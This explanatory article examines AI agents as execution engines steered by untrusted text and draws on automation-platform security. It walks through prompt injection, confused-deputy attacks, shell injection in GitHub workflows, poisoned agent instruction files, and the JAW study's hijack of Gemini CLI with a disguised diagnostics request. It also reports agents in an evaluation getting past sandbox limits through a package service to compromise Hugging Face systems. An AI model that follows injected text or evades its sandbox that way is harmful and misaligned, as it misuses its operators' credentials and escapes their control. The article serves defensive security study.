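# Tool-using AI agents as execution engines driven by untrusted input: the threat model and what automation platform security teaches about it

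## What it means to treat an agent as an execution engine

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to look up a record or send an email. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which writes either another request or a final answer. The harness also builds the text that the model receives and holds the credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Together, the model and harness form an execution engine, a component that uses its own credentials to carry out operations specified by its input.

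Automation platforms are an older kind of execution engine. IFTTT, GitHub Actions and n8n all store workflows, sequences of steps that an author fixes in advance, and run them when an event occurs, such as a customer submitting a form, a programmer proposing a code change or a timer going off. The steps access other systems, so the platform also stores credentials for those systems. An agent has the same parts but chooses its steps as it runs, based on the text it reads. Some products combine the two in agentic workflows, where at least one step hands control to an agent. Security engineers know a good deal about attacking and defending automation platforms, and the question is how much of that knowledge still applies when a language model chooses the steps.

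### One support desk, built twice

A small online shop wants to automate its customer support. Its first version is a workflow that starts when a customer submits a form with an order number, a reason chosen from a menu and a free-text message. The first step looks up the order in the shop's database. The second checks whether the parcel is more than ten days late and the order cost less than 50 euros. If so, the third uses the payment service to refund the amount recorded in the database, and the last fills in an email template and sends it to the address on the order. All other requests go to a member of staff. The platform holds three credentials, for the database, the payment service and the mail account. The customer's message passes through the whole run as a string that no step interprets.

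The second version is an agent. The shop writes its refund policy in plain English and gives the model four tools: read a ticket, look up an order, issue a refund, and send an email. Customers can now write whatever they like. A customer who reports that one of two mugs arrived cracked and wants to keep the other can get half the money back and a sensible reply, which the form could not provide. The three credentials are the same as before, but the customer's message now helps determine which operation runs next and with what values, which it did not do in the workflow.

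### The agent loop

*How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the loop in five steps, which run as follows in the shop.

1. The harness sends the model a prompt. It contains the shop's instructions, the ticket and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments.
2. The model returns a tool call: a structured request that names one operation, say the order lookup, and supplies an order number.
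3. The harness extracts the arguments and queries the database with the shop's credentials.
4. The harness adds the model's request and the database's answer to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call, normally a closing message.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, unchanged, so a ticket that enters in the first round is still there when the model chooses its tenth tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of calls, and when the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve the substance. Something a stranger wrote can therefore influence decisions made long after the agent read it. Codex also gives each message a role (system,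 developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), which Bolin says indicates how much weight the content should have. The role guides the model, but the harness does not enforce it.

As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." It outputs text, such as a refund request, and no money moves until the harness sends that request to the payment service with the shop's key. To the payment service, the call looks like any other from the shop, because it carries a valid credential and no record of which sentence, in which document, led the model to propose it.

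Some tools run outside the operator's own software. Web search and a few other tools run on Anthropic's servers, and the application usually sees the call only after it has finished. Codex applies its sandbox (a set of limits on file and network access) only to its own shell tool. Tools that users attach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, must enforce their own guardrails. Anyone who wants to check an agent's actions must first find out where each one runs.

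### Strangers' text and borrowed authority

Untrusted input is any content that someone without the agent's authority can write or influence. In the shop, the ticket is untrusted. The delivery note in the order record is also untrusted because the customer typed it at checkout, even though it comes from the shop's own database.

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a model follow the wishes of the text's author instead of the model's operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. Security engineers call this an indirect injection because the applicant never touches the recruiter's system and only writes something that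 the system will later process. (The SQL injection in the title is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.) Prompt injection is possible because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data within a prompt.

If a model has no tools, the damage is limited to bad text. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, sorts threats by how much autonomy an agent has and places confused-deputy attacks at the level where the agent gains tools. A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

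Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the company gave it special permission to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

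Hardy then rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to name such files. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant access to it. The user would supply a capability for the output file and the company would supply one for the statistics file. A file name alone would no longer be enough to open a file.

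The shop's agent is in much the same position. It acts for the customer, who wants a refund, with the authority of the shop, which can refund anyone. Hardy's point about the extra permission also applies. An agent that reads tickets and drafts replies for staff may be harmless, then become dangerous when somebody connects the refund tool, even though its instructions haven't changed. David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce the risk and limit the impact. That seems right about the model but less clearly right about the whole agent, because Hardy's remedy never relied on the compiler's judgement, and nothing about language models prevents a harness from restricting what a request can reach.

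### The parts that have to work

The vocabulary for such restrictions is about fifty years old. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) asked for the US Air Force how people with different clearances could share one computer when one of them might be hostile and able to run his own programs on it. Commercial systems at the time could not support this safely, because their designers had built the controls to contain accidents. An agent's permission settings are worth checking for the same weakness, since some of them exist to stop a well-meaning model from deleting the wrong folder.

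Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defended it mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also narrows an audit, because few programs could have misused any given permission. The shop's agent only needs to read orders, so its database credential should not allow it to change them.

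A reference monitor permits or rejects each action according to a policy. The US government's catalogue of security controls, in the entry reproduced by CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires the monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. "Always invoked" is the principle of complete mediation, which means that every security-relevant action passes through the monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder drew two consequences from this principle that are awkward for agents: the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and designers should distrust any shortcut that remembers an earlier approval instead of checking again. With an agent, every request comes from the model, and the harness cannot readily tell whether the shop's instructions or the customer's message prompted it.

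The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. It includes hardware, firmware and software, according to *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, applies the concept to agents. It includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in the trusted base, and excludes the model and, in general, the tools and whatever they return. In the shop's case, a refund limit in the harness's code is part of the trusted base, but the same limit in the model's instructions relies on an untrusted component to follow it.

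The paper tests these principles against eleven published attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. Its table marks excessive privilege in six of them and incomplete mediation in three. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have. The attacks were classified after the fact, in a paper arguing for the principles, so the table is better evidence that these older principles can describe the new failures than that applying them would have prevented the attacks.

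Complete mediation is also hard to achieve in practice. In one incident that the paper discusses, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal evaluations with some model-level safeguards switched off. The sandboxes restricted direct network connections but let the agents use a shared service for downloading software packages, which could send requests to the internet on their behalf. That service was also a confused deputy, but here the less privileged party was the agents themselves, with no outside attacker directing them.

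### The planning assumption

The model chooses each tool call based on its entire prompt, including text that strangers wrote. Nothing reliably prevents that text from influencing the choice, and the harness executes the call with its own credentials. A working rule for security is therefore that anyone who can write text the agent reads may be able to choose its next tool call.

David C states this in terms of damage. When a system acts on a model's output, the impact of an injection is the worst that could follow from "giving an attacker direct access" to the system's tools and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). He repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. No shop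 would give its customers the key to its payment service, so an agent that reads their tickets should not have free use of that key either. This is a severe restriction, because refunds were a large part of why the shop wanted an agent. Either something other than the model has to decide which refunds go through, or staff have to handle them. David C accepts that some projects will fail this test, and advises that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

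*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, since revised) goes further. It treats the model as an untrusted component and makes no assumption about its behavior, whether a bad action comes from an attacker's text, an ordinary error or an objective learned in training. It draws a comparison with an operating system kernel, which must safely handle any call a hostile program might make. Its threat model even allows for the model attacking the reference monitor. On this view, a forbidden action is not a security violation if the monitor blocks it. A shop could still be secure even if every malicious input manipulates its model, provided the monitor and the policy are sound.

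Treating an agent as an execution engine is a worst-case assumption. Models often don't obey text an attacker feeds them, and how often they resist has to be measured. The paper accepts that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks and ease the load on other defences, but it objects to relying on them alone. David C likewise recommends techniques that mark out untrusted text, under the modest heading "Make it harder". The reason to plan for the worst case is close to a point Anderson made about "tiger teams", groups that tested commercial computer systems by trying to break into them. He knew of no team that had failed, but argued that a failure would show only that the system's security was unknown, not that the system was secure. Similarly, when a model resists a batch of injections, its operator still doesn't know whether it is secure.

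The assumption also limits what an attacker can do. An attacker who steers the agent can make only the tool calls that the harness will execute, and sees their results only if some tool sends them out again. This is useful to a designer, who can list the permitted calls without predicting anything about the model. However, the paper concedes that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what its owners meant, and checking that remains an open research problem. For example, if the shop's monitor allows any refund under 50 euros, it will allow a refund of 49 euros to a customer whose parcel arrived on time.

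## How automation platforms are attacked

An automation platform has triggers, connectors and a runner, as well as its workflows and credential store. A trigger is the event that starts a workflow. The runner executes the workflow's steps, and connectors turn those steps into calls to outside systems. The runner may be a rented virtual machine or a process on the company's own server. In the shop's workflow, the trigger is the customer submitting the form, and the order lookup, refund and email each go through a connector.

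Automation platforms had security failures before anyone added a language model to one, and they still do. Fixed steps seem to limit what a customer can do by filling in the form, but the stored credentials often allow far more than the workflow does. A step can run a customer's text as code, and some triggers make it easy to run a stranger's program with access to the owner's credentials.

### Credentials that allow more than the workflow

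IFTTT ("If This Then That") lets people write rules that join one trigger to one action, such as turning off the oven when the smoke alarm goes off. It used to call these rules recipes and its connectors channels. A user connects a channel through OAuth, a protocol in which a service issues a token that lets another program act on the user's account without having the password. The token's scope defines what the program may do. These are usually bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them.

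*Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017) measured how much authority IFTTT had collected this way. It recorded the authorization sessions of 128 services in 2016, when the platform had 297 channels. At 122 of them, the user had to accept everything IFTTT asked for or refuse the connection. Only four let the user choose which data or devices to share. In 107 sessions, the requested scope was blank, generic or just the word "ifttt", so the request alone did not show what the token could do.

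To find out, the team obtained tokens with the same scopes and tried them on the services' API functions. They called each function twice, once with a working token and once with one they had corrupted, and compared the error messages to distinguish permission errors from errors caused by the made-up input. They tested 941 functions across 24 channels. Eighteen of the channels, or 75%, could reach functions they did not need, an average of 26 each. The team counted conservatively, so the true excess may be larger. But the 24 channels were popular services and internet-connected devices that the team was able to test, so the 75% may not hold for other channels.

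The paper distinguishes two kinds of excess privilege. Recipe-channel overprivilege arises because the user authorizes a whole channel, but a recipe uses only one trigger and one action. The average channel offered 3.5 triggers and two actions, so a token that served a single recipe could usually do more than the recipe needed. Channel-online-service overprivilege means that the token gives access to functions that no recipe on the channel could use. For example, the Google Drive channel only created files and added to them, but its token could also delete them. The Facebook channel posted messages and photos, but its token could also start refunds. IFTTT could have ended recipe-channel overprivilege by requesting a separate token for each recipe. Preventing the other kind also depends on the services, since IFTTT cannot request a narrow scope that a service does not offer. Even narrow scopes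 do not guarantee that a token is limited to what the channel needs. Facebook's token could start refunds although its scopes were relatively fine-grained and users could change them.

The shop has the same problem: its payment key can refund any order, and the limits on refunds exist only in the workflow.

Decoupled-IFTTT, the prototype that gives the paper its name, assumes that an attacker already controls the cloud service that runs the recipes. A separate program on the user's phone sets up the recipes. It holds a broad token, which it never sends to the cloud service, and uses it to obtain narrow tokens that each work for one recipe. For example, if a recipe emails every new item on a shopping list to a fixed address, the mail service issues a token that only permits sending mail with the parameters the user chose.

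With only that token, an attacker could still send the email at any time, as often as they liked. The mail service therefore also requires proof that the trigger occurred. When someone adds an item, the shopping-list service produces a digitally signed record containing the time, a validity period, the trigger's name and the item. The cloud service must forward this record with the token. The mail service checks that the signature is genuine, that the record is newer than the last one and has not expired, and that the trigger, function and parameters match what the phone registered at setup. If the recipe has a condition, such as a temperature above 80 degrees, the service that carries out the action checks that too, because a compromised cloud service could ignore it.

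These checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each run of a test recipe and lowered throughput by 2.5%, from 96.5 to 94.0 requests a second, a drop smaller than the standard deviation of either measurement. Getting services to cooperate is a larger obstacle, because every connected service has to issue narrow tokens and verify signed records. The prototype ran with two services that the team had built itself.

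The design also lets whoever controls the cloud service read the data passing through it. *Walnut* (Schoettler, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a platform that keeps this data confidential as well. *If This Then What?* takes up the separate question of where recipes themselves send private data. Another limit is that the recipe must exist before it runs, because the phone names the function and its parameters in advance. Finally, the signature proves only that an event happened, so if a stranger can add items to the shopping list, even harmful text from them arrives with a valid signature.

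### Input that becomes code

The shop's first version was safe from the customer's message because no step interpreted it. GitHub Actions shows how easily an author can lose that property. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, and on a typical public repository anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a bug report or request with a title and a body. GitHub Actions runs workflows that the project's maintainers store as files in the repository. A step either runs a command in a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, or calls a reusable component, confusingly also known as an action. This step prints the title of each new issue:

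```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
jobs:
  show-title:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: echo "${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
```

GitHub replaces the expression in double braces with the title, writes the result to a temporary script, and then starts the shell. By the time the shell reads the line, nothing separates the part the maintainer wrote from the part the stranger wrote. The quotation marks offer no protection, because a title can contain quotation marks too. A title with suitable punctuation can therefore end the maintainer's command and start another. Lobacevski (2021), in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, describes this flaw and recommends passing the title through an environment variable, a named value that the system hands to a program when it starts:

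```yaml
      - env:
          TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
        run: echo "$TITLE"
```

The script is now the same for every issue. The shell parses the command before substituting the value of `TITLE`, so it prints the title as a string whatever characters it contains. This removes the flaw without anyone having to judge whether a title looks suspicious.

Cleaning the text is less reliable. *ARGUS* (Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in the open-source project Dynamo that replaced every double quotation mark in an issue's body with a hyphen before using the text in a shell command. This stopped a stranger from closing the quotation, but the workflow remained vulnerable because the shell also runs certain commands inside double-quoted text.

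Maintainers also have to recognize which values strangers control. Issue titles are an obvious case, but Lobacevski notes that branch names (a branch is a named line of changes in a repository) and email addresses can also carry a command, because their formats allow enough punctuation. In the reusable actions that Muralee and colleagues analyzed, branch names made up about three quarters of the untrusted sources and issue titles only 4%.

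A value that one component handles safely may still reach another that interprets it as code. Lobacevski found this flaw in an action that copied GitHub comments into Jira, a system for tracking work. The action accepted a template and filled in its blanks. Users who followed its mistaken documentation inserted the comment with GitHub's own expression syntax, so GitHub put the untrusted text into the template before the action evaluated it. Any template code in the comment then ran.

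n8n has had flaws of the same type. OSV's *n8n has Unauthenticated Expression Evaluation via Form Node* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how someone without an account could get text evaluated as an expression through the platform's form component. The entry scores the flaw, CVE-2026-27493, at 9.0 out of 10, which counts as critical, while n8n rates it one level lower, as high. Another flaw, in GitLab's advisory database, comes close to the shop's own arrangement. It affects workflows that anyone on the internet can start and that put untrusted input directly into the body of an email. The underlying mail library could treat that text as a file path or web address, which might disclose files from the server. A workflow that forwarded customers' messages to staff in this way would meet the condition, though its author never asked for anything to interpret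 them.

A command injected into a GitHub workflow can use anything the workflow run has access to. GitHub gives each run a temporary token for the repository, and maintainers can add secrets, such as the key for publishing a new release. The token expires when the run ends, but Lobacevski points out that an automated attack can use it within a fraction of a second. GitHub also removes secrets from its logs, which protects against accidental leaks but not against an attacker who disguises the secrets. Until February 2023, the token could change the repository by default. GitHub then made read-only access the default for new repositories, which limits the damage from an injection but does not prevent one.

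### A stranger's program with the owner's keys

Open-source projects also invite strangers to send them code. A contributor copies the repository, changes the copy (called a fork) and opens a pull request, which proposes that the project adopt the changes. Most projects test the changes automatically, which means running code that the maintainers have not yet read.

GitHub's ordinary trigger for this, `pull_request`, limits that danger by giving runs on proposals from forks a read-only token and no other secrets. This is too restrictive for some chores, such as labelling the proposal or commenting on it, so GitHub added a second trigger, `pull_request_target`. It gives the run access to secrets and, unless the maintainers restrict the token, permission to change the repository. It takes the workflow, and by default the code, from the project's own main branch. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*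 explains that these privileges are safe as long as only the project's trusted code runs.

The arrangement breaks when a maintainer wants to test the stranger's code and also needs a secret, perhaps to download a private component. The maintainer chooses the privileged trigger and tells the workflow to fetch the code from the pull request. Fetching the code does no harm, but the next step builds or tests it using build instructions the stranger wrote. Security engineers call this attack a pwn request. It resembles the accident at Tymshare, where the compiler let a user choose where its output went, but it is more dangerous because the stranger chooses the program that runs.

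Building a project runs more code than many maintainers expect. GitHub Security Lab notes that installing a project's dependencies can run scripts that a contributor added. Leaving secrets out of the workflow does not remove the risk, because the repository token is still in the runner's memory.

The lab's remedy is to split the work between two workflows. The first uses the ordinary trigger, builds the untrusted code without privileges, and saves its results to a file. When it finishes, the second runs with privileges and reads the file to post a comment. The second must treat the file strictly as data, because if it runs a program saved by the first, the stranger's code gains access to the secrets.

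Some projects instead have a maintainer label each proposal as safe before the privileged workflow starts. The lab accepts this only as a temporary fix, because the contributor can push new code after the maintainer applies the label and before the run begins. The maintainer may also overlook something.

GitHub's documentation describes a default policy for public repositories that blocks the `pull_request_target` trigger unless the maintainers have set their own policy. At first the policy only records the runs it would have blocked, and GitHub has announced that enforcement will begin on December 2, 2026. The standard component for fetching code now refuses code from a fork's pull request under this trigger unless the workflow's author sets an option named `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`. That check does not cover workflows that fetch the code by other means, and other privileged triggers can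 produce the same flaw.

### How common the flaws are

ARGUS is a program that uses taint analysis to find code injection vulnerabilities in GitHub workflows. It marks every value a stranger can control and follows it from step to step, including through reusable actions, to see whether it reaches a point where it could be executed as code. Muralee and colleagues ran ARGUS on 2,778,483 workflows, collected in late 2022 from about a million public repositories, and it flagged 27,465, or about 1%.

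Most of those were low severity, because an attacker would gain no secrets and no power to change the repository. The team manually checked all 3,643 high-severity reports and random samples of 1,000 medium and 1,000 low, and confirmed 5,298 of the 5,643. Of the confirmed cases, 4,307 were high or medium severity, meaning an attacker could compromise the repository, although the medium ones first require a maintainer to approve something. The 4,307 is an undercount because the team checked only 1,000 of the 7,443 medium reports. If the medium sample's accuracy of 98.5% held for the rest, the total would be about 10,650, or 0.4% of all workflows. The team also found 80 vulnerable actions, which pass their flaws on to workflows that use them.

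GitHub (2023), whose Security Lab worked with the researchers, confirmed the findings with its own checks. Fixing the flaws was slow. The team opened issues in 1,730 repositories asking for a private channel to report them. When the paper was written, 185 of these repositories had received a report and 93 had fixed the problem. GitHub's detection query had missed 2,780 of the 4,307 more serious cases, and GitHub has since added taint tracking to its scanner.

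Three years later, Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) reported that 38% of organizations had at least one workflow open to script injection or a dangerous trigger. ARGUS's 1% is a share of workflows rather than organizations, so the higher figure does not show that workflows got worse. If 1% of workflows were flawed and the flaws were independent, an organization with 48 workflows would have a 38% chance of having at least one flawed workflow. Datadog also sells a scanner for these flaws, and its post gives neither the number of organizations examined nor the share of the flaws that an attacker could exploit.

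The evidence that attackers use them is better. Datadog describes a pwn request against Nx, a set of build tools, that came more than four years after GitHub published its advice on preventing such attacks. It also describes hackerbot-claw, an AI-powered campaign against workflows that mishandled untrusted input. According to the security company StepSecurity, the campaign ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. It also targeted one of Datadog's repositories, where the company says its existing controls stopped the attack.

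A case from June 2026 shows how a project can undo a protection it already has. Snowflake, a data company, had a public repository with a workflow that copied new issues into the company's internal Jira and passed each issue's title safely through an environment variable. On June 18, a commit co-authored by GitHub's Copilot Autofix, an AI tool that proposes code fixes, removed the variable and pasted the title directly into a shell script. Nagli (2026), in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira*, attributes the change to the AI. The new script tried to escape quotation marks, but that code ran too late, after GitHub had inserted the title. The workflow also had a condition that looked like an access check, but it compared a value that is always empty when someone opens an issue, so everyone passed.

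Five days later an automated research tool from Wiz, Nagli's company, found the flaw and used it to obtain a Jira credential with read access to engineering, security compliance and bug bounty projects. Snowflake restored the safe pattern the same day and replaced the credential, and its audit logs showed no access by anyone else. The account comes from Wiz, which is promoting its tool, but it includes the changed code, which is enough to explain the flaw. A human could have introduced the same flaw. The safe and unsafe versions behave identically on ordinary titles, so tests that use only ordinary titles will miss it.

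### One breach, every connected service

In all these cases the attacker exploits a badly written workflow. A flaw in the platform can put well-written workflows at risk too, as n8n's recent history shows. n8n is open source, and companies can run it on their own servers or pay for a hosted version.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-21858 Detail* describes a flaw in n8n, from version 1.65.0 up to but not including 1.121.0, that let an attacker read files on the server through certain workflows that use forms. The official record, MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026), gives it the maximum severity score of 10. The attacker needs no account, and no user has to click on anything. According to n8n (2026), the server must have an active workflow that begins with a form and ends by returning a file through it. The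 shop's refund workflow doesn't meet this condition because it ends with an email, but if a colleague has built a workflow that does on the same server, the shop's files are exposed as well.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) cites reports of public demonstration code that combines this file-reading flaw with an earlier one, CVE-2025-68613. Without needing an account, the attacker first extracts sensitive data and then uses it to run commands on the server. A third flaw, CVE-2026-21877, allowed a user with an account to make n8n execute untrusted code. SC Media reports that n8n also scored this flaw 10 and that it affected the hosted version too.

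More vulnerabilities followed in February. One, described in OSV's *n8n's Improper File Access Controls Allow Arbitrary File Read by Authenticated Users* (2026), let anyone with permission to create or modify workflows read sensitive files from the server. An employee allowed to automate one task could therefore read files belonging to the whole platform.

In January 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Shadowserver, an organization that scans the internet for exposed systems, had counted more than 105,000 n8n instances vulnerable to CVE-2026-21858, out of more than 230,000. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* later put the number at nearly 60,000. Both figures probably overstate how many instances an attacker could have entered, because an outside scan can't easily detect whether a server has the kind of workflow that n8n says the attack requires.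 By either count, tens of thousands of operators had not yet installed an available fix.

Such a breach spreads because workflows run with nobody present to type a password, so the platform must be able to use every credential on its own. Encrypting the stored credentials does little against an attacker who controls the platform, because the platform must be able to decrypt them. Fernandes and colleagues make this point about an older version of OAuth, in which a stolen token is useless without a separate signing secret. An attacker who compromises the platform gets the secret too. They also considered tokens that need frequent renewal, which would let the services cut off a compromised platform, but only after somebody noticed the compromise.

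The connected services can't easily detect the attack, because the credentials are valid and the rules that limited what the caller could do were steps on the platform. An attacker who takes over the shop's platform can skip the check for late parcels and call the payment service directly.

GitHub plans to limit what each workflow can reach. According to Datadog, GitHub's March 2026 roadmap includes secrets tied to particular workflows and a firewall for outgoing traffic from runners. A secret tied to a workflow resembles a recipe-specific token, but GitHub enforces the restriction itself. In Decoupled-IFTTT the receiving service enforces it, so the restriction still holds if the platform is compromised. Without such a restriction, a patch stops attackers from using the same flaw again, but they may already have copied the credentials, and the operator has to replace them at each connected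 service.

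## What an agent inherits from the platform it runs on

Adding an agent to a workflow leaves most of the platform as it was. The same events start the run, the same runner carries it out, and the agent can use whatever an ordinary step could use. On GitHub, that can include the repository's contents, the text of issues and pull requests, the repository token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services (Microsoft, 2026). Maintainers set up this access for fixed jobs such as running tests or deploying code, but an agent decides how to use it after reading the issue.

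### What a stranger can reach

Some agentic workflows on GitHub start when somebody comments on an issue. Sisaku Security's *GHSL-2025-091*, a write-up of a code injection flaw, notes that anyone able to comment can set off this trigger and that the run has access to secrets. The run may also have permission to change the repository. StepSecurity describes an attack on a non-agentic workflow with the same kind of trigger. The workflow ran a script whenever a comment contained a certain command, without checking who had commented. The attacker opened a pull request with an altered script and then commented to run it. Against an agent, the comment alone may be enough, because it starts the run and becomes part of the prompt.

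When an agent labels an issue or approves a pull request, the maintainers and their other workflows see an action by the project's own bot. A stranger who steers the agent can therefore make decisions that nobody would accept from the stranger directly. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on agents in build pipelines, lists possible results that include approval of a malicious pull request, backdoored build settings, and a repository token posted in a public comment. The token's permissions determine how much of this is possible. With a token that can only read code and add labels, the agent can't backdoor the build settings, but it can still apply a false label.

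An agent usually requires its own credential, the key used to bill model usage. Adding an agent to a workflow that needed no outside keys therefore introduces one, and anyone who copies it can run the model at the project's expense.

An attacker also needs a way to get stolen data out. A runner can contact addresses across the internet unless someone restricts it, but the attacker may not need that access, because a code-review agent has to post its review somewhere, and on a public repository anyone can read it.

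Less obviously, an agent also inherits the folder it works in. Coding agents load instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md from that folder. *GitInject* describes pull requests in which a stranger includes such a file. When the runner fetches the stranger's branch, the agent treats the file as instructions from its operator. The attack works even if no step builds or tests the stranger's code.

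If the shop ran its support agent on n8n, an incoming email would start the run, replies would go out from the shop's address, and the platform would hold the shop's three credentials. Every customer email would reach an agent that can use all three credentials, even though customers could not use them directly.

### Three conditions for a hijack

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the misuse of such an agent "agentic workflow hijacking". Their attacker is an outsider. On GitHub, the attacker is not a maintainer, a collaborator or a member of the organization. On n8n, the attacker has no account in the workspace and cannot manually run, edit or approve a workflow. The attacker can do only what any member of the public can, such as open an issue, propose a change, fill in a form or send an email. The maintainer who built the workflow means no harm. An attack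 succeeds if the outsider's text makes the agent leak a secret, read or change data that the outsider cannot access, or send requests to a connected service as the outsider directs.

A workflow is hijackable, in the paper's terms, when three conditions hold together:

1. The attacker's text becomes part of the prompt.
2. Sensitive credentials are accessible while the workflow runs.
3. The agent is able both to read those credentials and to disclose them.

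Removing any one of these prevents credential theft, the main result of the GitHub attacks that the paper lists. An attack that changes something requires fewer of them. A customer can talk the shop's agent into an undeserved refund without seeing the payment key or getting the agent to disclose anything. The customer's text only has to reach the prompt, and the agent has to be able to call the refund tool. Hiding the key from the agent is worthwhile, but it would not stop this refund.

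### How JAW tests a workflow

The team built a program called JAW to find hijackable workflows. It first looks for a route from something an outsider can do to a step that starts an agent. Each branch on the route has a condition, such as a comment beginning with a certain word. JAW collects the conditions along the route and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. The solver may choose the text of a comment, but it cannot give the outsider a maintainer's approval or a secret. If it finds suitable values, the route is feasible. If a condition depends on code that JAW cannot analyze, JAW labels the route unknown. ARGUS, the earlier tool for finding code injection, ignores the conditions between steps and does not follow the run into the agent's own code, so it cannot determine whether a route is feasible.

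JAW then runs a copy of the workflow with a marker in the text fields the outsider controls, and records the request that reaches the model. The record shows which fields arrive, whether the workflow has shortened or cleaned them, and what warnings surround them.

In the third stage, which concerns the tools, JAW intercepts the model's replies and substitutes its own tool calls, which the harness handles as if the model had made them. This measures what the harness permits, regardless of what the model would have requested. That is the right thing to measure for anyone who assumes in their planning that an attacker may choose the agent's next tool call.

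JAW starts its attack only at this point. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes a text along with the tool calls that text should produce. JAW checks that the harness would execute those calls, runs the whole workflow, and revises the text if the attempt fails. For credential theft, it counts a success only when a secret that the team planted appears where an outsider could see it, such as in a comment, a commit or a web request. The secret may be encoded, and a model can help write a program to decode it, but the result must exactly match the planted value.

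### What the 4,174 hijacked workflows show

Fendley and colleagues collected 112,568 workflows from GitHub repositories with at least one change in the year to March 2026, and all 9,154 public templates in n8n's gallery. They report that JAW could hijack 4,174 of the workflows (3.7%) and eight of the templates (0.09%). The GitHub cases involve 15 reusable actions, including the official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen and Cursor. The n8n cases involve two official nodes (steps). A chat message could alter a database query in one template, and a Telegram message could run commands in another.

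The share of *agentic* workflows that JAW could hijack would be more informative than 3.7%, but the paper does not report how many workflows contain an agent. JAW hijacked 37% of the agentic workflows if one in ten workflows contained an agent, or about 19% if one in five did. The sample is also much smaller than the roughly one million repositories ARGUS covered, and the paper does not explain how the team chose the sample from GitHub's active repositories, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

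The flaws in the 4,174 workflows come from 15 shared actions, an average of 278 workflows per action. Fixing one action can therefore protect hundreds of workflows once they adopt the fix.

The team demonstrated these vulnerabilities on copies. It placed the GitHub workflows in private repositories, with invented secrets and permissions that it controlled, and ran them on its own machines. The original repositories may hold less valuable credentials or restrict them more tightly. The count of eight flawed n8n templates doesn't show how many workflows are exposed. Users copy and adapt templates, so there could be hundreds of exposed workflows or none.

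### Why the Gemini action's defences failed together

run-gemini-cli is Google's official action for running its Gemini CLI agent inside GitHub workflows. It had defences in both the prompt and the code, while five of the 11 GitHub and n8n cases that the paper lists individually had neither.

In the workflow that JAW attacked, a comment addressed to the agent by name started the run. The workflow put the comment in a section of the prompt reserved for user input, with a warning that this section was untrusted. Gemini CLI added its own safety rules, and the model's training gave it some tendency to refuse harmful requests. The harness allowed only a short list of shell commands, such as those that display or search files, and kept secrets out of each command's environment variables.

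JAW's text looked like a bug report requesting routine diagnostics and contained no explicit request for a secret. The warning and the training both depend on the model recognizing that something is wrong, so a plausible request could get past both. The command list limited which programs the agent could run but did not adequately limit what those programs could read. The harness still held the secrets on the same machine, where a permitted command could read them. The agent could also post issue comments as a normal part of its job, and the attacker could read those comments.

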